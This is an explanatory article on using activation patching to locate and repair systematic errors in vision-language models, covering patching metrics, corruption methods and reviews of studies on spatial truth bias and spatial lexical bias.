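# Using activation patching to repair systematic errors in vision-language models

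## How activation patching works in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about images. Many of their mistakes are systematic. For example, a model may report chairs in rooms that have none, or confuse left and right, across hundreds of unrelated photographs. Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a network produce such an error. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies a chosen internal state from one run into the other, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and checks whether the answer changes.

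An engineer would want a fixed change to the model that works on images nobody has tried it on. A pasted state can turn a wrong answer into a right one without providing such a change. The experimenter may only have found where the error arises, or the answer may have flipped because the pasted state came from a run that was already right. A paper that demonstrates one of these three results has not thereby demonstrated the others.

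Patching requires access to a network's internals, so nearly all of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 24 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, rather than from large commercial systems.

### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a puppy lying on grass and asked whether the animal is a puppy or a goat. A vision encoder first divides the photograph into small squares (a 24 by 24 grid in LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research). It turns each square into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. A connector then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model takes in. These vectors, called image tokens, represent pieces of the image in the language model's input sequence. LLaVA's connector keeps the number of vectors the same, so 576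 squares produce 576 image tokens. Other connectors merge neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence.

The image tokens join the question's tokens, which are also vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, in a single sequence. The language backbone, the language-model part of the VLM, processes the whole sequence together. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First, the layer's attention heads, of which there are a few dozen, each compute a set of weights over other positions and add a weighted mix of information from them. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, adds its own output. After the last layer, the model's output head turns the residual stream at the final prompt position, the last-token state, into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The entry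 with the highest logit becomes the first piece of the answer.

In these backbones, a position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens therefore contain no information about the question. At some layers, attention heads must move the relevant image information to the text positions, and eventually to the last one. Much patching research tries to find where this happens and whether it happens correctly.

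The models in the table below differ in ways that matter to an experimenter. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worked with the first seven. The details of Llama-3.2-Vision come from *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | From image to language backbone | Image tokens in the sequence | Backbone layers |
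|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP encoder, connector | 576 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | encoder, connector merges 2 × 2 neighbours | 132 (median) | 28 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | encoder, connector packs 1,024 squares into fewer tokens | 256 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | encoder, connector merges 2 × 2 neighbours | 70 (median) | 32 |
| Idefics3-8B | SigLIP encoder, connector | 169 | 32 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | Pixtral encoder, merging connector | 81 | 40 |
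| Gemma 4 12B | no encoder, a single linear projection | 280 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | encoder, then cross-attention layers | none | 40 |

Unlike the other models, Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image features outside the text sequence, and 8 of its 40 layers use cross-attention, in which heads at the text positions draw on those features directly. The residual stream therefore has no image positions to overwrite, so the experimenter must intervene on the encoder's features or on the output of the cross-attention layers. Liu and colleagues wrote a separate adapter for each model family so they could run the same experiment on all of them. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the component that most strongly supported correct answers was a cross-attention layer near the bottom of the stack. Image information enters there, which is some reassurance that the procedure finds components the model really uses.

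### The three runs

The logic comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out what would happen to an outcome if one intermediate variable took the value it would have had under a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the text-only version with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. If a state copied from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", that state was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in its new setting. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, brought the procedure to VLMs with a tool for BLIP, an early model for answering questions about pictures. With the puppy, it goes like this:

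1. In the clean run, the model receives the photograph and the question, and the experimenter saves its internal states. The model outputs "puppy".
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the same question with an altered image, one that no longer leads to "puppy". The experimenter records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the altered image again, but at one chosen place the experimenter overwrites the state with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual on whatever they now receive.

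The donor run supplies the state, and the recipient run receives it. In the list above, the clean run is the donor, but the roles can be reversed, which changes what the experiment tests.

Researchers learn little from one patch, so they usually repeat the third run for every layer, position or component of interest, average the results over many image pairs, and plot them as a heat map. This takes a lot of compute. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so patching each head separately takes 1,024 runs for each image pair. Attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, needs less compute, and Bhutani and colleagues use it to rank image tokens by their likely effect.

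Donor and recipient states also have to line up. Qwen's models vary the number of image tokens with the picture's resolution, so the two images need the same pixel dimensions. Otherwise, position 40 in one run will show a different part of the scene from position 40 in the other. Bhutani and colleagues report checking, before they trusted any result, that zeroing each chosen location changed at least one answer and that restoring the full set of clean states at the first patchable location brought back the clean answer. These checks matter because software that silently fails to paste anything produces the same output as patching a location that has no effect, and much of the evidence on repair consists of null results.

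### Measuring what a patch did

The standard yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat", read at the final prompt position:

Δ = logit(correct answer) − logit(wrong answer)

Liu and colleagues define two quantities from it. The indirect effect (IE) is the change that the patch brings about, and the total effect (TE) is the whole distance between the clean run and the corrupted one:

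IE = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

TE = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

The recovery rate is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery rate = IE / TE

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and that pasting the clean image-token states into the corrupted run at some layer raises it to +1.5. The total effect is 3 − (−2) = 5, and the indirect effect is 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5. The recovery rate is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7.

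The patch in this example also changes the output from "goat" to "puppy", because +1.5 is above zero. A patch that brought the difference only to −0.5 would have a recovery rate of 0.3 but leave the answer unchanged. The flip rate separately measures the share of cases in which an intervention changes the answer to the one named in the test. It depends heavily on how close to zero the difference is in the recipient runs before patching, because a small increase can flip the answer when the difference starts just below zero.

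Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how such numbers can mislead. They prefer the logit difference to probabilities because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. But the logit difference can also mislead. In the invented example, a patch that simply breaks the network could leave "puppy" and "goat" with equal logits. The difference would then be 0 and the recovery rate (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, although the patch had restored nothing about the puppy. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers to catch this, and comparing several metrics.

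The recovery rate can also mislead when the error is systematic, because the three runs assume that the model gets the clean image right. If the model labels a clear photograph of a puppy "goat", restoring the clean states restores the mistake, and a recovery rate near 1 means that the wrong answer has returned. An experimenter can instead compare how components behave in right and wrong runs, as Liu and colleagues do, or use a donor from a different image or question that the model handles correctly. However, such a donor differs from the recipient in more than the error.

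### What to copy, and in which direction

The coarsest patch replaces the residual stream at one layer for a whole block of positions, such as all image tokens. Finer patches replace the output of one MLP or one attention head at one position. Path patching is finer still, because it sends the altered output to only one chosen later component, while all others receive the old value. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and then moving to finer ones.

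A coarse patch is easier to make work but harder to interpret. For example, the residual stream at layer 15 contains the accumulated output of the 14 layers before it, so a successful patch there shows only that the information needed for the answer had reached the patched positions by then, not that layer 15 contributed to it.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Pasting clean states into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting corrupted states into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean states are necessary to keep it. The two methods can identify different heads. Suppose a model names a puppy correctly only if one head finds the animal and another picks out its ears. Denoising one head at a time misses both, because the other head is still working from the corrupted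 image. Noising identifies both, because corrupting either one in a clean run loses the answer. If either head were enough by itself, denoising would identify both, because restoring one would bring the answer back. Noising one head at a time would miss them, because the other would still produce the answer.

Real networks contain both arrangements. Text-only language models have backup heads that compensate when a main head fails. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. VLMs show a similar overlap. When Liu and colleagues restored a whole group of important components together, the joint effect averaged 0.32 of the sum of the separate effects across five models, so adding up single-component results would overstate the joint effect by a factor of about three.

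An attempt at repair is nearly always a denoising experiment, in which a state from a donor run with the right answer is pasted into a recipient run with the wrong one. Success can show that the pasted state is sufficient to correct the answer for that pair of runs. It doesn't show whether the model's ordinary errors arise at that location. Noising the same location in correct runs would be the natural companion test.

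### The corruption changes the result

Researchers studying text models settled early on two ways to corrupt a prompt. They either add random noise to the vectors of the key words or replace the words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on the GPT-2 family of text-only models and got different results. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. Word swaps produced almost no peak there, and the peak under noise was two to five times higher. On a task of identifying the right name in a sentence, the methods picked out different attention heads, and noise made one head that was known to help appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur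 in normal use, where its components stop working as usual. They don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks word swaps gave the sharper peak.

Images are harder to corrupt than text, since a picture has no obvious equivalent of swapping one word. Palit and colleagues used noise, multiplying all 577 vectors of BLIP's image encoding by a random factor. They tested questions about colour, which BLIP answers well (80% correct), and restored one layer and one token at a time. Almost all of the recovery came from the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. They suggested that the model might process vision and language separately until the end, or that the final layers might override earlier ones that also matter somewhat. They tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, between a level that made patching trivial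 and one that made restoration impossible. They could not explain why performance did not fall steadily as the noise grew.

A third reading is that the noise produced the pattern. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOTICE, a visual counterpart to the word swap. It uses pairs of real photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass, or a happy face and an angry one. The corrupted run then receives an ordinary picture, and both runs have a definite answer. On BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching with these pairs pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers, whereas patching with noise had pointed only to those in the last layers. On BLIP, pairs made by using an image generator to repaint one element of a photograph gave much the same results as the real pairs.

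This is decent but inconclusive evidence that the noise contributes heavily to the late-layer result for BLIP. Golovanevsky and colleagues defend their method partly by noting that middle layers also appear important in text-only models, but agreement with earlier findings is a weaker test than agreement with a known right answer, which nobody has for these networks. The real pairs also differ in background. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between donor and recipient, so patching between a puppy and a goat will not reveal components that detect animals in general.

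NOTICE also suggests that results from one architecture may not hold for another. In BLIP, which uses cross-attention, some of the most important heads linked a word to the matching region of the image. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered across tasks and for both image and text inputs had a less recognisable function, mainly spreading attention away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise dominate it.

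Some researchers still use noise to corrupt the image input. Liu and colleagues corrupt every visual token in all five of their models with Gaussian noise at three times the tokens' standard deviation. Noise is convenient because it works on any image and doesn't require a second, paired image. But it can fail completely, as the standard noise-based method for tracing stored facts did in LLaVA.

The most direct test of how much the choice of corruption matters in VLMs is *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, August 2026). It patched single tokens inside vision encoders and compared blur with DDPM noise, the kind that image generators learn to remove. For each token, it reported a recovery rate and the overlap between the token's patch of the image and a box drawn around the relevant object. In CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, the correlation between recovery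 rate and overlap was 0.062 over 100 samples. In larger models, the correlation was about as weak under either corruption, but the size of the strongest token's effect differed between the two corruptions.

| Model | Correlation with target region, DDPM noise | Correlation, blur | Recovery from strongest token, DDPM noise | Recovery, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
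| Qwen-2.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.38 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.00 |
| InternVL | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.49 |

LLaVA-1.5 appears to depend on single tokens more than any other model under noise, whereas Qwen-2.5 appears to do so under blur. Testing only one corruption could therefore give a misleading ranking. With DDPM noise, the spread across runs is also larger than several of the differences between models. Kumar S and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They ran most models ten times for each corruption, but ran InternVL six times and SmolVLM only once, and they draw no conclusions from the SmolVLM run.

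Their finding that influential tokens often lie outside the object needs a qualification, because low overlap scores alone do not establish it. They measure overlap as the area shared by the patch and the box, divided by the combined area of the two, so a patch wholly inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. One of their examples of a mismatch, a token with a recovery rate of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could therefore be entirely inside the target's box. Other highly ranked tokens in the same example had no overlap at all, so the finding may well still hold.

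The experimenter also chooses the donor. A matched donor, such as the same photograph before blurring, differs from the recipient in one known way. The donor can instead be random or deliberately unrelated. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports patching heads associated with a visual function using states recorded during a language function, and vice versa, to keep donor and recipient as unrelated as possible. A drop in performance after such a patch shows that the heads mattered, but not what information they carried.

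Using unrelated donors is also the best way to avoid mistaking damage for repair. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, found one attention head in InternVL3-8B where pasting in a donor's state corrected 16 of 50 wrong answers. Random noise of the same magnitude in the same place corrected 7, and a vector of zeros corrected 5. The same patch on a neighbouring head corrected none. The location clearly matters, but close to half of the apparent repair needed no donor, because a change in any direction will correct some wrong answers to a yes/no question. The difference between 16 and 7 is also only borderline significant (p = 0.056).

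### When the donor already contains the answer

In the late layers, the last-token state holds little more than the answer the model is about to output. Copying that state from a run that is about to output "puppy" into any other run makes that run output "puppy" too, whatever image it received. This is an answer transplant, a patch that succeeds only because the donor state already contains the donor's answer. It looks exactly like a repair when the donor's answer is also right for the recipient. At the deepest layer they tested, Bhutani and colleagues found that restoring all the positions after the image recovered the right answer in 99 to 100% of cases, which reflects how far the computation had already gone by that layer. Restoring the image tokens there recovered it in 0 to 2% of cases.

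The largest possible patch at one layer replaces the activations at every position. The later layers receive nothing else, so the first word of the output must match the donor's. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) includes full-sequence patches between photographs with an altered colour and ordinary ones, and the answers flip as expected. This confirms that the software works, but it doesn't show where in that layer the relevant information is.

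Zhang rules out transplants by requiring that the donor's correct answer differ from the recipient's. Suppose the recipient shows a chair, and the model wrongly answers "no" when asked whether there is one. The donor must then be an image for which "no" is correct and the model answers "no". If the patched run produces "yes", the word cannot have come from the donor. But on yes/no questions, this rule means pasting a state from a run that leads to "no" into a run that already leads to "no", and hoping for "yes". This would probably rarely work, even at a location that was fully responsible for the error. Multiple-choice questions allow a fairer test. If the correct option is B for the donor and C for the recipient, a transplant yields B, while a patch that restores a general ability to use the picture yields C.

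Patching has two cheaper relatives, and both often appear beside it as evidence that a model "knows" an answer it fails to give. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as whether the picture contains a chair, from internal states. If the probe does well on new images, the information is present in those states. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output head to a state from a middle layer, as if that were the final one:

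p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation step, W is the matrix that turns states into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer ℓ.

Probes and the logit lens don't intervene on the model, so they can't show that later layers use the information they find. In five models, Bhutani and colleagues could still decode answers with both methods at layers where restoring the image tokens no longer recovered the right answer. Zhang applied the logit lens to wrong answers about whether an object was present, and found that the right word ranked first at some middle layer in 74.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B. Layer-level patching with strict donors then corrected 0 of 50, 0 of 44 and at most 1 of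 50 errors, respectively.

The strictness of the donors accounts for some of that contrast, and the lens figures are less conclusive than they look. A middle layer showed "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases where the model wrongly output "no", but showed "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly output "yes". Layers that lean towards "yes" regardless of the picture would produce exactly this pattern, so a correct reading from a middle layer is weak evidence that the network has computed the right answer.

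### Three kinds of repair

An oracle patch corrects one case with a donor that would not be available in practice. In the standard example, Bhutani and colleagues correct a model's error on a blurred photograph by patching in states from the sharp original. Anyone who had the sharp original could simply give it to the model, so the experiment is useful mainly for diagnosis. It shows which states are enough to correct the error, and it puts a rough upper limit on what other repairs at the same place could achieve. The test is closer to real use when the donor is made without the sharp original, for instance by running the blurred photograph through restoration software.

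A fixed edit is a change to activations that is set in advance and applied to every input without a matched donor. It is often a steering vector, a fixed direction that the experimenter adds to internal states to shift the output in a chosen way. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* adds a multiple of such a vector at every position of one layer, and keeps adding it for each word the model generates. Steering only the last position is common in text-only models, but visual information is spread across hundreds of image tokens. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the output of selected components by a number between 0 and 0.75 in every run, which weakens or disables those components.

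A fixed edit uses no donor, so the answer can't leak in from one, but its layer, direction and strength can be overfitted to the test images. If the same images are used to choose these settings and to score the edit, the score will overstate how well the edit works. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on 100 samples and reported results on 400 others. A fixed edit also applies to inputs that the model already handled correctly. Pushing the model towards "no" will stop it from reporting chairs that aren't there, but will also make it miss some real ones, so the change in overall accuracy should be reported with every flip rate.

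A weight update is a lasting change to the model's parameters, made by further training or by directly editing chosen matrices. Some fixed edits are equivalent to weight updates. Multiplying a component's output by 0.5 in every run has the same effect as halving that component's output weights (and its bias, if it has one), and adding a constant vector at every position is the same as changing a bias. But training can also change how a model responds to some inputs and not others, which adding a constant vector cannot do.

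*Weight Patching* (2026), a study of text-only models, distinguishes where information takes effect from which parameters give rise to a behaviour. Activation patching identifies the points where information is restored, routed or gathered while the model runs. Finding the responsible parameters takes experiments on the parameters themselves, though many papers proceed as though activation patching showed which weights to change. If a head passes on an error that an earlier layer made, for example, patching that head will still correct the answer.

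## Agreement with false statements about where objects are

Some vision-language models agree with almost anything a prompt claims about where objects are in a picture. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, measured this error in four models and used activation patching to look for its source in two of them. In LLaVA-1.5, patching corrected the wrong answer in about 23% of cases. All of these corrections changed TRUE to FALSE, which would also happen if a patch made the model output FALSE more often regardless of the picture.

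### The audit and its two scores

Thube's audit, MATS (Multimodal Audit for Truthful Spatialization), draws on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a dataset of 10,972 image-caption pairs. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) built VSR by showing annotators two photographs of the same two kinds of object and asking for a spatial relation that held in only one of them. People find the captions easy to judge. Two annotators who labelled a sample of 500 as true or false averaged 95.4% correct.

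For each true caption, such as "The red car is left of the blue truck", MATS adds an inverted version that swaps "left" with "right" or "above" with "below". A separate set contains absurd statements, which are plainly false of their images and concern colours, the presence of objects, or positions ("The couch is above the teddy bear"). The model receives an image, one statement, and an instruction to answer only TRUE or FALSE.

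The Spatial Consistency Score (SCS) is the share of caption pairs for which the answer changes when the relation is inverted. The Incorrect Agreement Rate (IAR) is the share of absurd statements that the model calls true:

SCS = 1 − (pairs with the same answer to both versions / all pairs)

IAR = absurd statements answered TRUE / all absurd statements

| Model | SCS | 95% interval for SCS | IAR |
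|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.2% | 0.2–6.4% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 3.1% | 0.9–9.9% | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 57.1% | 44.1–69.4% | 12% |
| SigLIP-Base | 68.2% | 55.6–78.9% | 8% |

The widths of the intervals imply small samples of about 55 to 85 pairs per model, so LLaVA's 1.2% is probably a single changed answer. Even so, the top of LLaVA's interval is far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

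A model that always answered FALSE would also have an SCS of zero, so only the IAR shows that LLaVA mostly repeats TRUE. If LLaVA had answered TRUE at random to 78% of statements, its answers to the two versions of a caption would have differed in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of pairs, but they differed in about 1%. This suggests that its answers depend on what the two versions share, such as the image and the objects named, and hardly at all on the relation. The calculation is rough because the two scores use different statements.

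An ordinary accuracy test gives a similar result. *Open-Source Multimodal Moxin Models with Moxin-VLM and Moxin-VLA* (2025) lists LLaVA-1.5-7B at 51.47% on VSR, and *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) puts the score for always giving the more common label at 51%.

Some inverted captions are also true. A potted plant can be to the left of a bench from the viewer's position and to its right relative to the direction the bench faces. In VSR, a caption counts as true if it holds from either viewpoint, so TRUE is sometimes the correct answer to both versions. That lowers the best possible SCS, but it can't explain a score near 1%, because many objects have no front, and "above" and "below" rarely depend on the viewpoint.

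The contrast with CLIP and SigLIP is harder to interpret. These models produce no text, so Thube counted whichever caption they scored as closer to the image as their choice. Because they must choose one caption, they can't agree with both. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) leaves CLIP out of its VSR tests because CLIP has no straightforward way to label a single caption true or false. Guessing between two captions would give an SCS of about 50%, which is inside CLIP's interval. A fairer comparison would check whether LLaVA's logit for TRUE, minus its logit for FALSE, is higher for the true caption than for the inverted one. LLaVA may rank the two correctly and still output TRUE for both. In that case, raising its threshold for answering TRUE would correct many of the errors.

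Thube attributes the agreement to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, and especially to methods that reward agreeable answers. Rewording the prompt or asking the model to reason before answering did not reliably help, which suggests that phrasing alone does not cause the agreement. But the study does not compare a model before and after instruction tuning. The explanation based on rewards also fits LLaVA-1.5 poorly, because its developers trained it on captioned images and then on sample instructions with answers, without a stage that rewards the answers people prefer.

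Unbalanced training data is at least as plausible a cause. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and blame a lack of such questions in its training data. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis for newer results on visual illusions. All the models it covers were nearly perfect on genuine illusions but did far worse than chance on images altered so that the illusion no longer held.

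### Patching a rejection into an acceptance

Each LLaVA trial used one photograph and two false statements about it. LLaVA rejected one statement in the donor run and accepted the other in the recipient run. Thube copied states from attention heads or MLP blocks in the donor run into the recipient run, and counted a success if the answer became FALSE. The study included 420 trials, and LLaVA's overall success rate was about 23%. Thube does not report how many different images or statements the trials covered, so this rate may not apply to LLaVA's errors in general.

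Attention layers produced more corrections than MLP blocks, and within the most effective layers, a handful of heads worked repeatedly while most corrected almost nothing. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some independent support for this pattern. It uses attribution patching, which takes less compute than activation patching, and also traces spatial features to a small set of heads in the middle layers. But if each trial patched one head, 420 trials would give the 64 heads of just two layers fewer than seven trials each, too few to rank them with much confidence.

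Thube locates the effect in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA-1.5 has no cross-attention layers because its image tokens share a single sequence with the text. The term might loosely mean attention from text positions to image tokens, but Thube does not show that the effective heads do this. Layers 7 and 8 stand out in Thube's layer-by-layer results, and they are only about a quarter of the way through a 32-layer backbone, so they are not "mid-to-late" unless those labels number only the layers tested.

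The depth of a successful patch affects what its success could mean. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, read LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal states while it answered questions about whether an object was present. They could decode the object's presence from layer 8, and the model's wrong "Yes" by layer 12. If spatial judgments form at similar depths, a patch at layer 7 or 8 comes too early to simply copy in a finished answer.

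Patching could change the answer to FALSE without improving how the model handles the original statement. The donor and recipient contain different statements, so the pasted state may carry over part of the donor's statement. Later layers would then be processing, at least in part, a statement that the model already labels FALSE.

Thube also patched from random donors. If matched donors work better than random ones, the effect can't come merely from disturbing the network or from pasting in any state with typical statistics. Thube plots this comparison for CLIP, and matched donors do have a larger effect. For LLaVA, Thube reports that the effects survive the same controls but gives no success rate for random donors. That rate matters because random noise produced close to half as many corrections as a real donor in Zhang's experiment on InternVL3-8B. Even a large gap between matched and random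 donors would not explain the direction of the effect, unless the random donors had also led the model to answer FALSE.

In CLIP, patching individual heads had little effect. Patching the pooled and projection stages, where CLIP condenses the image into the vector that it compares with a caption, raised the cosine similarity with the correct text by about 0.05 to 0.07 on average. In one example about colour, it rose from 0.18 to 0.25. Most patches had almost no effect. CLIP calculates its score directly from this final vector, so replacing it is bound to change the score, and the result is weak evidence of where an error begins. Thube does not report how often the shift changed which caption scored highest.

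### Testing on true statements as well

Thube does not report pasting the same states into runs where LLaVA correctly accepts a true statement. Those answers would stay TRUE if a patch restored the connection between the relation and the image, but many would change if it pushed the model towards FALSE. Thube also does not recalculate either audit score after patching. A patch that always produced FALSE would have a success rate of 100% and bring the IAR to zero, but the SCS would also be zero.

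An intervention can correct errors on false statements and still lower overall accuracy. In an invented example, a model accepts 95 of 100 true statements and 78 of 100 false ones, so 58.5% of its answers are right. An intervention then changes 23% of its TRUE answers to FALSE regardless of the image. This corrects 18 of the 78 errors on false statements but also makes the model reject 22 true statements it used to accept, so overall accuracy falls to 56.5%. If the intervention had corrected the same 18 errors without affecting the true statements, accuracy would have risen to 67.5%.

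Overall accuracy isn't a sufficient check, because a method can raise it by shifting all answers in the same direction. Bendre and colleagues studied contrastive decoding, a family of methods that run the model a second time on a degraded input and adjust the answer using the difference between the two sets of logits. They used POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a photograph, where the correct answer is "Yes" for half the questions. A useful correction should lower the score of a wrong "Yes" and leave a correct one intact. The best-known method, which adds noise to the image, moved both towards "Yes", by 3.32 logits when "Yes" was wrong and 3.60 when it was correct.

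Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. Although a constant contains no information about any image, the best one raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested, which were designed to make the model rely on the image. They chose the constant on the same questions they scored it on, but a single number can overfit 9,000 answers only slightly.

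Whether such a push helps depends on which answer the model already favors. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of questions on one part of POPE, and the noise-based method raised its accuracy there from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "Yes" too often, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. The low rate of "Yes" answers on the first part also shows that the model's readiness to agree in Thube's audit is not a general habit.

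Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran the two-sided test on a text-only model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model was edited with a fixed steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion a user expresses. For each topic, Buchan presented both sides, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. The vector cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also cut agreement with correct statements of scientific fact by 20%. Testing only the false versions of those facts would have missed this damage, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

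A more selective edit seems possible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which also studied text-only models, found that steering along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often the models accepted users' misinformation but left genuine agreement almost unchanged. Neither result shows what would happen in LLaVA, but the two-sided test is worth running there because some interventions fail it and others nearly pass.

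### Repairs proposed but not built

Thube's patches are oracle patches, because the experimenter must know that both statements are false before choosing a donor. Thube proposes three kinds of lasting repair as future work, without building or testing them: fine-tuning or partly disabling the effective heads, retraining CLIP's projection stage on contradictory captions, and using a model like CLIP to check a VLM's answers.

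Thube acknowledges that patching even the best locations corrects only a minority of errors, that success depends on the donor, and that the results come from particular model versions, a narrow set of relations and a forced TRUE/FALSE format. Thube also warns that a future repair could make a model reject valid statements, though that concern applies equally to the patches already tested.

The proposal to use CLIP as a checker looks weak for spatial statements. CLIP's SCS is not clearly better than guessing, and CLIP was one of four models that struggled to reach 70% accuracy when Liu, Emerson and Collier tested them on VSR. It might catch a claim about an object that isn't there, but it would often miss a caption that swapped left and right.

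## A spatial answer option that draws the model to the wrong choice

Thube patched individual answers but did not build a lasting repair. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for a related error and tested it on new images. Some models correctly choose "left" when the options are "left" and "right", but switch to "behind" when it is added as an option. Ma and colleagues call this spatial lexical bias, because the added word seems to draw the model towards its option. They trained a small addition to the language backbone, and accuracy on the worst cases rose from 2.2% to 91.7%. It is unclear whether patching contributed, because the training covered the whole backbone, not just the places patching had identified.

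### Scoring every order of the options

Ma and colleagues tested nine open-weight models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 3D software to render three sets of 2,000 images. One set shows a sphere and a cube on a plain background, another replaces the cube with a dog, and the third shows the sphere and dog outdoors. In each image, one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other, as seen from the camera, and the distance between them is always the same. The model receives a multiple-choice question about where one object is relative to the other and must answer with the letter of an option.

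The order of the options can change a model's answer. *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (2026) reports this for fourteen vision-language models, and *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong* (2025) examines the problem in spatial questions. Ma and colleagues therefore count an image as solved only if the model chooses the correct option in every possible order, which means 2 correct answers for two options, 6 for three, and 24 for four.

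By this measure, LLaVA-1.5-7B solved 37.2% of images with two options, 8.3% with three and 0.9% with four. Some of that drop comes from the scoring. A model with no bias towards a particular word that was right 95% of the time on each order independently would have a strict accuracy of 90% with two options, 74% with three and 29% with four. It is therefore more informative to compare questions with the same number of options.

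To study the error in its clearest form, Ma and colleagues selected extreme cases. Each case combines a model, an image set, a true relation, a wrong alternative and an added word, which makes 648 possible cases. They kept the 55 in which strict accuracy was 100% with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points when the added word became a third option. These cases came from seven of the nine models, with 36 from the three LLaVA models. The two models with no qualifying cases, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B, had largest drops of 57.0 and 76.8 points.

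With only two options, the model chose correctly by a clear margin in these cases. On matched prompts, the probability of the correct option fell in all 55 cases, from an average of 0.828 before the extra word appeared to 0.297 afterwards.

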